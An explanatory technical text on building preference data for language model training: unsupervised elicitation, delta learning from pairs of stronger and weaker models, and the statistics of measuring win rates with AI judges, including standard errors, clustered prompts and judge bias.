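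Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) found in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* that ICM's labels matched people's everyday moral judgements at least 81 per cent of the time with each of four models. ICM was least accurate on questions about which of two outcomes is more pleasant, at about 60 per cent for two of the models.

### When the labels agree on the wrong thing

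ICM can recover only distinctions that the pretrained model already associates with the task. Wen and colleagues built a dataset in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the question "which poem is better?" suggests that mentioning the sun matters. A developer with an unusual preference has to describe it or supply labels.

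Labels can also be consistent but track the wrong property, which is harder to notice. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested related methods on political statements that differed in both truth and political leaning. When prompted to judge truth, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. Performance also fell when nearly all the training examples had the same correct label, or when some questions had no definite answer. No method reliably performed well. In preference data, ICM could similarly label responses by length or confident wording.

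Canavan and colleagues replaced ICM with a method that takes less compute, in which the model labels examples repeatedly with its previous labels in the prompt. They cite evidence that the resulting labels are about as accurate as ICM's. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues compared ICM with simpler methods in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* to find out which parts of ICM matter. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that methods of this kind favour labels with a short joint description under the pretrained model, and proves that this is the best way to use unlabelled data in its setting. Labels with a short joint description can still capture the wrong property, as with political leaning.

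### Judging responses against written principles

A developer can also write principles for what makes a response good and have the model judge its own responses by them. Anthropic introduced this approach, constitutional AI, in 2022. For the blue-sky prompt, the principle might be "match the explanation to the reader's age", and the model would pick the response that follows it better. The developer supplies a page of principles instead of thousands of labels.

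Wen and colleagues suggest using ICM to decide which response follows each principle, with people checking that the model interprets the principle as intended. This check is important because misreading a principle affects every pair it applies to. Prasad and colleagues cite evidence that models are also unreliable at judging whether their own solutions to complex problems are correct, so their method counts votes instead of asking the model whether an answer is right.

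### When more unlabelled prompts can replace labels

More prompts can make up for sampling variation, because the errors it causes are random. As with the swapped labels discussed earlier, training with an error rate of $e$ needs roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many prompts as training with correct labels. If the model is right 60 per cent of the time on every prompt, that is about 1.7 times as many for votes from 33 samples and about 4.6 times as many for votes from nine. Unlabelled prompts are often cheap enough to make this worthwhile.

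Adding prompts does not correct majority bias. A flaw in the model causes the same errors on every prompt it affects, and a voting filter keeps those errors if the model is confident. The filter also favours problems that the model can already solve most of the time, so the extra prompts mainly make existing abilities more reliable. That was enough to match training with known answers on GSM8K, but it fails on problems like those in AIME 2025 when the model can solve almost none of them.

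A developer can find out which situation applies by labelling a small sample. If the votes are wrong on 20 per cent of 200 randomly chosen prompts that passed the filter, the true error rate is probably within about six points of that figure. If the rate is low, the developer can leave the remaining prompts unlabelled. If it is high, the developer should spend the labelling budget on the kinds of prompt where the votes are wrong, or can instead build pairs from a stronger and a weaker model, which the next section covers.

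## Preference pairs built from a known difference in quality

A developer can make a preference pair without judging either response, by taking one from a source that is usually better and the other from a source that is usually worse. For example, a model with 3 billion parameters usually answers better than a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family, so the developer marks every response from the larger model as chosen. Some of these labels will be wrong, but producing them requires only the computing time to generate the responses. Unlike majority voting, the method doesn't depend on counting final answers, so it also works for open-ended prompts.

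In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (July 2025), Geng, Ivison and colleagues call this delta learning, after the difference (delta) between the two responses. They hypothesize that a model can improve from such pairs even when both responses are worse than its own, and even when imitating the chosen responses would make it worse.

### Counting bold headings

Geng and colleagues first tested the idea on the number of bold section headings in a response, which is easy to count. When asked to include bold sections, Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 on average. They had the same model write responses with exact numbers of headings and then trained it on about 16,000 examples.

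| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate responses with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| Imitate responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Imitate responses with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to another 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate responses with three headings lowered the number of headings it wrote, because it already wrote more than three. Training it to prefer three headings to two raised the number to 81, although no response in those pairs had more than three. In the last two rows, which are controls, reversing the pairs lowered the number and removing the difference in headings left it almost unchanged, so DPO by itself did not cause the increase.

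A response with 81 headings has too many. The model had started to put nearly every word in bold. It had learned from the pairs that more headings are better, but none of the pairs showed how many are enough.

Tests of general quality gave much smaller gains. Geng and colleagues took pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset and removed all responses from models about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better. Training Llama 3.1 8B to imitate the remaining chosen responses lowered its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. In another test, they trained the 8B model to prefer its own responses to the 3B model's, which raised its average to 64.3. Training on the reversed pairs lowered it to 63.2. Differences of half a point could be due to chance, but the drop from imitation is too large for that.

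### Matching a recipe that used GPT-4o

The main experiment compared delta learning with the *Tulu 3* recipe. The Tulu team had collected responses from strong models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to score them. Geng and colleagues started from the same instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter model and the same prompts, about 265,000 after removing duplicates. They generated one response to each prompt with a small model and another with an even smaller one, and always marked the larger model's response as chosen.

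| Preference data | Chosen model's own average | Trained model's average | Trained model on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 | 76.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 81.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 83.4 |
| Tulu 3 data, scored by GPT-4o | several models | 63.0 | 84.2 |

The averages cover 11 benchmarks. The best small-model pairs matched the GPT-4o recipe, and generating the responses took about 6 per cent of the computation. The 0.4-point lead means little because Geng and colleagues tried several settings and dataset sizes and kept the best of five random seeds. The Tulu team had also picked the best of several seeds.

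The small models were "weak" on average, but they were stronger than the student on some tasks. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1 on MATH, twice the student's starting score of 31.2, so the student's rise to 42.6 could come from better examples. The table's second row has the clearest evidence for the hypothesis. Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored only 66.2 on GSM8K, ten points below the student's starting score, and training the student to prefer its responses still raised the student's GSM8K score by almost four points.

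Using all the pairs was usually slightly worse than using a subset, but the smallest subset tried had 100,000 pairs. The experiment therefore shows that the labels can be free, but not that a small number of prompts is enough.

### Why DPO can gain where imitation hurts

Imitation trains a model to reproduce the chosen responses, including their faults. DPO trains it on the difference between the chosen and rejected responses, so faults that are equally common in both cancel out.

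Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive a formula that makes this precise. Suppose the chosen responses come from a distribution $p_c$ and the rejected ones, independently, from $p_r$. If responses $a$ and $b$ appear together in a pair, the odds that $a$ is the chosen one are

$$\frac{p_c(a)\,p_r(b)}{p_c(b)\,p_r(a)}.$$

DPO fits these odds with $e^{\beta[h_\theta(a)-h_\theta(b)]}$, so at the optimum $\beta h_\theta(y)$ equals $\log\big(p_c(y)/p_r(y)\big)$ plus a constant. The best policy is therefore

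$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_c(y\mid x)}{p_r(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose a student shows its working in 60 per cent of its responses, while the chosen source does so in 30 per cent and the rejected source in 20 per cent. Imitating the chosen source would pull the student down towards 30 per cent. When $\beta = 1$, the formula instead multiplies the odds that the student shows its working by $(0.3/0.2)/(0.7/0.8) \approx 1.7$, which raises the share to 72 per cent. When $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is $1.7^{10}$, or about 200, and the share rises above 99 per cent. Training normally stops well before the optimum, but the same mechanism explains how a gap of one heading could lead to 81.

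### The proof for logistic regression

Geng and colleagues proved that delta learning can work in logistic regression, where a classifier answers yes or no. Each input $x$ is drawn from a $d$-dimensional standard normal distribution. A classifier is a direction $\theta$, and it answers yes if $x$ lies on the side $\theta$ points towards. Its accuracy depends only on $\alpha$, the cosine of the angle between $\theta$ and the correct direction $\theta^*$. The classifier is always right when $\alpha = 1$ and does no better than guessing when $\alpha = 0$.

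The student has cosine $\alpha_0$. It learns to prefer the answers of one teacher, with cosine $\alpha_c$, to those of a worse teacher, with cosine $\alpha_r$. Training raises $\log p(y_c\mid x) - \log p(y_r\mid x)$, a simplified version of the DPO objective. The proof goes as follows, with every direction scaled to length 1:

1. The update from one input is proportional to $(y_c - y_r)\,x$, where each answer is 1 or 0. If the teachers agree, the update is zero, so mistakes they share have no effect.
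2. Averaged over all inputs, the update points along $\theta_c - \theta_r$.
3. The part of this that points towards $\theta^*$ is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$. It is positive whenever the chosen teacher is better, however bad both are.
4. The rest comes from the teachers' errors and does harm if it adds to the student's own errors. Let $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ be the parts of the three directions at right angles to $\theta^*$. The student starts to improve if
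$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\; e_c-e_r\rangle.$$
5. In many dimensions, unrelated directions are almost at right angles to each other, so the right-hand side is usually close to zero.
6. With large enough batches and small enough steps, training on samples stays close to the average update.

For a student that is right 80 per cent of the time and teachers that are right 70 and 60 per cent of the time, 2,000 dimensions are enough for at least 90 per cent of teacher pairs to help. But if the three sets of errors are unrelated, the student's accuracy peaks at only about 80.2 per cent. With unlimited training, the student would end up aligned with $\theta_c - \theta_r$ and its accuracy would fall to about 57 per cent, which is a reason to stop early. The proof shows that two weak teachers can improve a better student, but it doesn't explain a gain of six points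 on language benchmarks.

### Gaps that do not help

To find out which quality gaps work, Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored a sample of each model's responses from 1 to 5. The trained model's average performance rose with the gap between the paired models' scores until the gap reached about 0.55, then levelled off.

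Two of the 21 datasets made the student model worse. Each paired chosen responses from the 72-billion-parameter model with rejected responses from a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. DPO lowered the probability of both the chosen and the rejected responses. Geng and colleagues suggest that this drop is especially harmful when even the rejected response is much better than anything the student writes, because training then discourages good behaviour.

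A larger model can also be worse in some respects, and training on the pairs passes those weaknesses to the student. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to trick into answering harmful requests than the 1.5-billion-parameter version. After training on pairs of their responses, the student's average score on three tests of resistance to such tricks fell from 90.1 to 74.7. It also fell, to 79.1, after training on the Tulu 3 data, so the gap between the Qwen models probably accounts for only part of the drop.

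### How often the larger model is right

GPT-4o agreed with the size-based labels on 80.5 per cent of the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs. A model trained on GPT-4o's own labels did no better, averaging 62.9 compared with 63.4 for the size-based labels.

In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (June 2026) checked labels that favour the larger model's response against known answers. They used seven pairs of models, three on grade-school mathematics and four on questions that require searching for information. Exactly one response was correct in only 17.6 to 23.6 per cent of response pairs. Among those, the larger model's response was the correct one in 84.5 to 89.1 per cent of the search pairs but only about 66 to 67 per cent of the mathematics pairs. In the remaining pairs, one response may still have been better reasoned, but comparing final answers can't detect this.

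If a third of the labels are wrong at random, the earlier formula $1/(1-2e)^2$ implies that training needs about nine times as many pairs as it would with correct labels. For the search pairs, the factor is about 1.8.

All seven model pairs improved Qwen3-8B, even though it was stronger than any of the models that supplied the responses. Training on 7,473 mathematics problems, with one pair per problem, raised its average on four reasoning benchmarks from 72.5 to between 73.3 and 77.2, depending on the source. Pooling the pairs from all three sources gave 74.9, less than the best source alone. Sun and colleagues reached 79.3 by training a separate set of added weights on each source and then merging the sets.

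They also found that the method failed with ZeroSearch, a family of search models trained with a simulated search engine instead of a real one. Preferring the responses of its 7-billion-parameter model to those of its 3-billion-parameter model lowered the student's score on a search benchmark by 1.3 points. Sun and colleagues suspect that the two models had trained on simulated searches of different difficulty and so differed in ways unrelated to quality. They saw a similar failure with another family of search models. Because a difference in size doesn't guarantee an improvement, a developer needs some held-out questions with known answers to check that a new pair of models helps.

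### Four combinations of right and wrong

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (April 2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, tested delta learning on Nemotron-8B, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning. Training it to prefer a 7-billion-parameter model's solutions to a 3-billion-parameter model's, without checking any answers, improved its mathematics about as much as training it on pairs of right and wrong solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. Training it to imitate the 7-billion-parameter model's solutions made it worse.

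They then tested whether the chosen solution has to be right. For the same 3,500 problems, they built four sets of pairs from one model's solutions: right over wrong, right over right, wrong over wrong, and wrong over right. All four raised the average mathematics score, which was 71.1 before training. Right over wrong raised it the most, to 73.0, and wrong over wrong the least, to 71.9.

Lee and colleagues conclude that much of what the model learns comes from the quality of the reasoning and not from the final answer. That could explain why wrong-over-wrong pairs help, since one wrong solution may contain a single slip while the other is nonsense. It fits the wrong-over-right pairs less well, because a wrong solution should on average contain worse reasoning than a right one from the same model. Training on these pairs should therefore have lowered the score, as training on reversed pairs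 did for Geng and colleagues. Part of the gain may be unrelated to which response was better. Lee and colleagues also kept the best checkpoint from each run, which would raise all four scores a little. A run with randomly assigned labels would have shown how much of the gain was unrelated to response quality.

### Selecting 1,000 to 5,000 pairs

In the same study, Lee and colleagues looked for the most useful of 16,500 pairs, in which a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen solution and a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one. A judge model, GPT-OSS-120b, rated every solution from 1 to 5 on five aspects of its reasoning. The researchers then trained on the pairs with the largest gap between the two solutions' ratings on one aspect.

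With 1,000 selected pairs, accuracy rose by up to 2.0 points on easier mathematics, 2.3 on harder mathematics and 0.8 on science and engineering questions. With 5,000 pairs, results matched and sometimes beat those from all 16,500. On the harder mathematics, the full set gave 60 per cent accuracy, and every set of 5,000 came within 0.65 points. Step coherence, which measures whether each step follows from the one before, was the most reliable aspect for choosing pairs.

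This saves training time but doesn't reduce the judging, because the judge had to rate both solutions to every problem five times each, for a total of 165,000 evaluations. The study also has no comparison with 5,000 randomly chosen pairs, which might have done about as well. With five aspects and three sizes to compare, a few of the selected sets would beat the full one by chance.

### Chosen quality or the size of the gap

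Pan and colleagues concluded that DPO depends mainly on how good the chosen responses are, which looks like the opposite of what Geng and colleagues concluded. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) had already argued that poor chosen responses limit DPO's performance, and proposed discarding them during training.

Pan and colleagues started from the same instruction-tuned Tulu 3 model, collected five responses to each of about 41,600 UltraFeedback prompts, and used a reward model to sort the responses into tiers from best to worst. The table gives the average reward scores and the trained model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

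| Chosen and rejected tiers | Chosen score | Gap | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 12.7% |
| Low over worst | −4.9 | 3.6 | 25.8% |
| Medium over worst | −4.2 | 4.4 | 26.7% |
| High over worst | −3.2 | 5.3 | 30.9% |
| Best over worst | −0.9 | 7.6 | 36.5% |
| Best over high | −0.9 | 2.3 | 33.6% |

The last row has the smallest gap but the second-highest win rate. In a further test that held the gap roughly constant, improving the chosen responses raised the win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap while keeping the same chosen responses added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

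Geng and colleagues also varied the quality of the chosen responses. They found that quality mattered when the model writing the responses was much weaker than the student, but that further improvements brought little once that model was about as good as the student. They measured the average score over 11 benchmarks. A ten-point rise on AlpacaEval adds less than one point to that average, so a large effect on chat could be hard to see. Pan and colleagues found the largest effect on AlpacaEval, while GSM8K scores stayed between 78.6 and 80.8 whichever tiers they used.

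The two findings are compatible in other ways. Both studies found that widening the gap stops helping much beyond some point, and most of the pairs Pan and colleagues used may already have been past it. Even their low-over-worst pairs doubled the starting model's win rate, as delta learning would predict. Geng and colleagues also found that chosen quality matters when the chosen responses are worse than the starting model's own, and Pan and colleagues' lower tiers may contain such responses. This is hard to check because Pan and colleagues give no reward scores for the starting model's responses.

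The formula for the best policy allows for both results. If the rejected responses come from the student and $\beta = 1$, then $p_r$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ cancel, and the best policy reproduces the chosen responses, so it cannot exceed their quality. Pan and colleagues tested a related case by drawing the rejected responses from the student as it trained. The win rate was 37.6 per cent, close to the 35.8 per cent from imitating the chosen responses. When both responses come from other models, the student can become better than the chosen ones. The GSM8K results from Geng and colleagues show that a model can improve on its chosen responses, though Pan and colleagues call it unreasonable to expect it to become much better than them.

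Experiments that strengthen only the model writing the chosen solutions can't show whether thequality of those solutions matters or the gap between them and the rejected ones. Lee and colleagues replaced the 7-billion-parameter model that wrote the chosen solutions with models of up to 49 billion parameters. Mathematics scores hardly changed, but science and programming scores rose. The same 3-billion-parameter model always wrote the rejected solutions, so the quality of the chosen solutions and the gap increased together.

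To decide whether to first improve the chosen responses or widen the quality gap between chosen and rejected ones, a developer can have a judge compare a few hundred chosen responses with the student's own responses to the same prompts. If the judge usually prefers the student's, improving the chosen responses is likely to help more.

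## How precisely a set of test prompts measures an improvement

A win rate measured from a judge's verdicts on a few hundred prompts would differ slightly on another few hundred prompts of the same kind. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured win rate and the true one, the rate an unlimited supply of such prompts would give.

### The standard error of a win rate

Count each prompt as 1 if the new model wins and 0 if it loses, and let $p$ be the true win rate. A win lies $1-p$ above the average and a loss lies $p$ below it, so the variance of one result is $p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$. Averaging $n$ independent results divides the variance by $n$, and the standard error is its square root:

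$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For win rates near 50 per cent, the standard error on $n$ test prompts is about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. The range within 1.96 standard errors of the measured win rate contains the true win rate about 95 per cent of the time.

| Test prompts | Standard error | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | ±9.8 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points | ±4.4 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | ±3.1 points |
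| 5,000 | 0.7 points | ±1.4 points |

### How many prompts a gain requires

A developer can calculate how many prompts a test needs before running it. The usual standard is a 5 per cent chance of a false positive when the models are equally good, and an 80 per cent chance (the power) of detecting a real gain of a given size.

1. If the models are equally good, the standard error is $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. A measured win rate counts as significant if it is more than 1.96 of these from 50 per cent.
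2. If the true win rate is $p$, measured win rates scatter around $p$ with a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. They clear the bar 80 per cent of the time if $p$ is 0.84 of these above it.
3. Adding the two distances and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2.$$

Detecting a true win rate of 55 per cent takes about 780 prompts, and detecting one of 52 per cent takes about 4,900. A quick approximation is 2 divided by the square of the gain over 50 per cent, written as a decimal (0.05 or 0.02), which gives 800 and 5,000.

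A test that is too small also exaggerates the gains it detects. On 100 prompts, a measured win rate must be about 60 per cent or more to be significant. If the true rate is 55 per cent, about one test in six will reach that level, and the gain measured in those tests will be at least about twice the real one.

### The benchmarks now in use

Most preference benchmarks are too small to detect gains of a few points. *PLC-DPO* (2026), which proposes a way to correct noisy preference labels, uses several common ones: MT-Bench and Vicuna with 80 prompts each, AlpacaEval with 805, and the UltraFeedback test set with 2,000. It runs only the first 200 AlpacaEval prompts to save on judging costs. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* introduced Arena-Hard with 500 prompts, and SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena* lists 500 hard prompts and 250 creative writing prompts for version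 2.0.

The last column of the table applies the formula above, assuming one win or loss per prompt.

| Test set | Prompts | Smallest true win rate detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench or Vicuna | 80 | 65% |
| AlpacaEval, first 200 | 200 | 60% |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | 56% |
| Arena-Hard 2.0, both parts | 750 | 55% |
| AlpacaEval | 805 | 55% |
| UltraFeedback test set | 2,000 | 53% |

AlpacaEval's software prints two error estimates, which are easy to confuse. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) reports standard errors of up to 1.9 points for the raw win rate and up to 0.26 points for the length-corrected win rate. The smaller estimate covers only the error in fitting the regression that corrects for length. It leaves out the variation due to which prompts are in the test, so readers can't use it to tell whether one model is better than another.

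### Comparing two models on the same prompts

When a judge compares a new model directly with the old one, every prompt tests both. Many papers instead compare each model with a fixed reference model and then subtract one win rate from the other. The standard error of that difference is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' results across prompts. It is 0 if they answered different prompts. On the same prompts it is usually positive, because a prompt on which the reference model does badly is easier for both to win.

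*LSC-DPO* (2026), for example, adjusts $\beta$ during DPO training and raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 17.7 per cent with ordinary DPO to 21.1. If the two models had answered separate sets of 805 prompts, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.0 points, and the gain of 3.4 points would be 1.7 standard errors, which is not significant. If they answered the same prompts and their scores had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would fall to 1.4 points and the gain would be 2.4 standard errors. Readers can't tell from the two win rates alone which standard error applies, so Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends publishing the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation.

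A correlation of 0.5 halves the variance, as doubling the number of prompts would. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, examined more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that pairing typically reduces the variance by about this much when each model answers each question once. The tests in that study all had right or wrong answers, so the reduction may differ for open-ended preferences.

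### Several responses per prompt

Part of the error comes from the randomness of the responses, and a developer can reduce that part without finding new prompts. Let $x_i$ be the chance that the new model wins on prompt $i$ when both models respond afresh. With $K$ independent pairs of responses to each prompt, the variance of the measured win rate is

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{between}} + \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{K}\right).$$

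$V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of $x_i$ across prompts, and $V_{\text{within}}$ is the average of $x_i(1-x_i)$, the variance from sampling responses to a given prompt. Only $V_{\text{within}}$ is divided by $K$.

Miller considers a case where prompts' chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that the variance is $1/12$ between prompts and $1/6$ within them. Sampling two responses per prompt instead of one cuts the total variance by a third, and sampling four cuts it by half, but no number of responses can cut it by more than two-thirds. The table applies these values to several layouts.

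| Prompts | Response pairs per prompt | Total pairs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1 | 128 | 4.4 points |
| 128 | 8 | 1,024 | 2.9 points |
| 128 | 8,192 | about 1 million | 2.6 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.6 points |
| 1,000 | 8 | 8,000 | 1.0 point |

A thousand response pairs on different prompts are more informative than a million on 128 prompts. (This is the effective sample size again, with $r = 1/3$.)

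*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* used 128 test prompts with 8,192 responses each. With that many responses, the average for each prompt is very precise. But if the gain in gold reward differs from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of $s$, the average gain still has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{128}$, or about $0.09s$. Halving that error would take 512 prompts. Every reward model was tested on the same 128 prompts, so some of this error cancels in comparisons between models, but not in estimates of how large the gain would be on other prompts.

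Averaging over extra responses helps most in combination with pairing, because pairing removes much of the variance between prompts and averaging reduces the variance within them. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a difference between two typical models must be 11 points to be significant without pairing or averaging, 8 points with either one, and 2 to 4 points with both, according to Wang. In a comparison of two training runs on 500 software problems, the difference was 1.7 standard errors with pairing alone and 3.5 when each problem's results were also averaged over five consecutive checkpoints.

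Some researchers try to remove the randomness by always taking the model's most probable next token, which is called greedy decoding. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) does this on the 805 AlpacaEval prompts to eliminate sampling variance. Miller advises against it, using a true-or-false test as an example. If the chances of a correct answer are spread evenly from 0 to 1, greedy decoding turns every chance above one half into a certain success and every chance below it into a certain failure. The variance within questions disappears, but the variance between them rises from $1/12$ to $1/4$, which equals the total variance with one random answer per question. The test is therefore no more precise, and taking more samples per question can't improve it. Wang found that the total error on a programming benchmark also stayed the same when the sampling was made less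 random. Greedy decoding can also change the score, so it makes sense only if users will get greedy responses too.

### Prompts that come in groups

The formulas so far treat prompts as independent. Test sets often contain several questions about one passage, several turns of one conversation or one request in several wordings, and a model that does well on one of these tends to do well on the others. Clustered standard errors allow for this:

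$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{g} D_g^2}, \qquad D_g = \sum_{i\in g}(s_i-\bar s).$$

Here $s_i$ is the result on prompt $i$, $\bar s$ is the overall average, and $D_g$ is the sum of the differences $s_i - \bar s$ over the prompts in group $g$. If results in a group tend to be above or below average together, $D_g$ is far from zero and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, the differences partly cancel and the standard error is about the same as the ordinary formula gives.

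MT-Bench has 80 conversations of two turns each, which gives 160 results. Treating them as independent gives a standard error of 4.0 points for a win rate near 50 per cent. If the same model always won both turns of a conversation, the standard error would actually be 5.6 points, the same as for 80 independent results.

Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on real tests with Anthropic models. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so its 9,622 questions give only about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which translates each of 250 mathematics problems into several languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. Several responses to one prompt also form a group, so a developer who samples ten per prompt should average them rather than count them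 as ten separate results.

### Intervals for small test sets

The 95 per cent range of 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of many independent results are approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that the approximation is unsafe with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for models whose true accuracy was spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. With 100 questions, the 95 per cent intervals based on the CLT contained the true accuracy only 92.5 per cent of the time, and less often with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the data many times, also contained it less than 95 per cent of the time.

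The problem is worst for very high or low scores. If a model wins on all of 20 prompts, the estimated standard error is 0 and the interval shrinks to exactly 100 per cent. Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements, both easy to compute. One is the Wilson interval, which for a measured rate $\hat p$ and $z = 1.96$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+z^2/n}\left(\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}\right).$$

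The other is a Bayesian interval, calculated from a prior in which every win rate is equally likely. After $S$ wins in $n$ prompts, the win rate has a $\mathrm{Beta}(1+S,\,1+n-S)$ distribution, and the interval is its middle 95 per cent. For 20 wins out of 20, the lower end is about 84 per cent with both methods.

The usual interval is fairly accurate for win rates near 50 per cent. With 100 prompts and a true rate of 50 per cent, it contains the true rate 94 per cent of the time. When the true rate is 95 per cent, which is more typical of safety tests, this falls to 88 per cent.

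In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered standard errors for grouped prompts were also too small when there was little data, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave intervals with the right coverage. The paired version of the usual interval failed on small tests too. A developer who compares two models on 80 prompts should therefore be cautious about a result that only just reaches significance.

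### A biased judge

More prompts measure the judge's preferences more precisely, but they don't bring them closer to people's. Let $\theta$ be the share of prompts on which people prefer the new model's response. Let $q_1$ be the chance that the judge agrees when people prefer the new model, and $q_0$ the chance that it agrees when they prefer the old one. The win rate that the judge reports then tends towards

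$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0).$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses an example with $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.7$. In a comparison of two models, these values mean that the judge agrees with people 90 per cent of the time when they prefer the new model and 70 per cent of the time when they prefer the old one. If people prefer each model equally often, this judge gives the new one a win rate of $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.60$, or 60 per cent. With 5,000 prompts, the 95 per cent range would be 58.6 to 61.4 per cent, which excludes the true rate of 50 per cent, because adding prompts narrows the range without correcting the judge's bias.

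A judge that errs equally often in both directions doesn't create a false gain, but it multiplies any real gain by $J = q_0 + q_1 - 1$, where $q_0$ and $q_1$ are its accuracies in the two directions. If both are 0.8, $J$ is 0.6 and a true win rate of 55 per cent appears as 53 per cent. Detecting the gain then takes $1/J^2 \approx 2.8$ times as many prompts, or about 2,200 instead of 780.

Real judges can be much worse than that. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI judges with the votes of Chatbot Arena users on responses from Claude Opus 4 and three other models. When the opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.2, one of the judges, agreed with 82 per cent of the votes for Claude and 64 per cent of the votes against it. When the opponent was Qwen3-235B, the figures were 64 and 50 per cent, which is close to guessing. Each figure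 comes from only about 20 votes and could easily be off by 10 points. Disagreement among users also limits these figures, as it limits reward model accuracy.

To see how much this matters, Chen and colleagues repeatedly calculated 90 per cent intervals from the judges' verdicts alone. When GPT-5.2 judged the Gemini 2.5 Pro comparison, nearly all the intervals contained the win rate from human votes, but none did for either judge on the Qwen comparison.

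The remedy is to have people label some of the prompts and use these to correct the rest. One method, prediction-powered inference, estimates the win rate as

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{rest}} - \hat p_{\text{labelled}}),$$

where $\bar Y$ is the win rate according to people on the labelled prompts, and the two $\hat p$ terms are the judge's win rates on the other prompts and on the labelled ones. The weight $\lambda$ is larger for a better judge. With people labelling a tenth of the prompts, the corrected 90 per cent intervals contained the true win rate about as often as they should. But they were 27 to 30 points wide. By the standard formula, the 41 to 49 human labels would have given intervals of about 24 to 26 points without any judge, so in this case the AI verdicts added no precision.

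Comparisons between models are especially unreliable because a judge may make different errors on each model's answers. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had AI judges mark two models' answers to biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge, Mistral Large, rated it 12.7 points less accurate, with a 95 per cent range of 7.9 to 17.3 points. The judge's $J$ was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of labels increased the error, making Gemma appear 33 points less accurate. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly showed Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points.

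In that test the judge marked answers as right or wrong, so the numbers don't apply directly to win rates. But preference training often changes the length and style of responses, which could also change how often a judge errs. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model, and weakening the claim if they are high or differ between models. For a preference-trained model, this means getting human verdicts on its own responses instead of relying on an agreement rate measured on an older model's responses.

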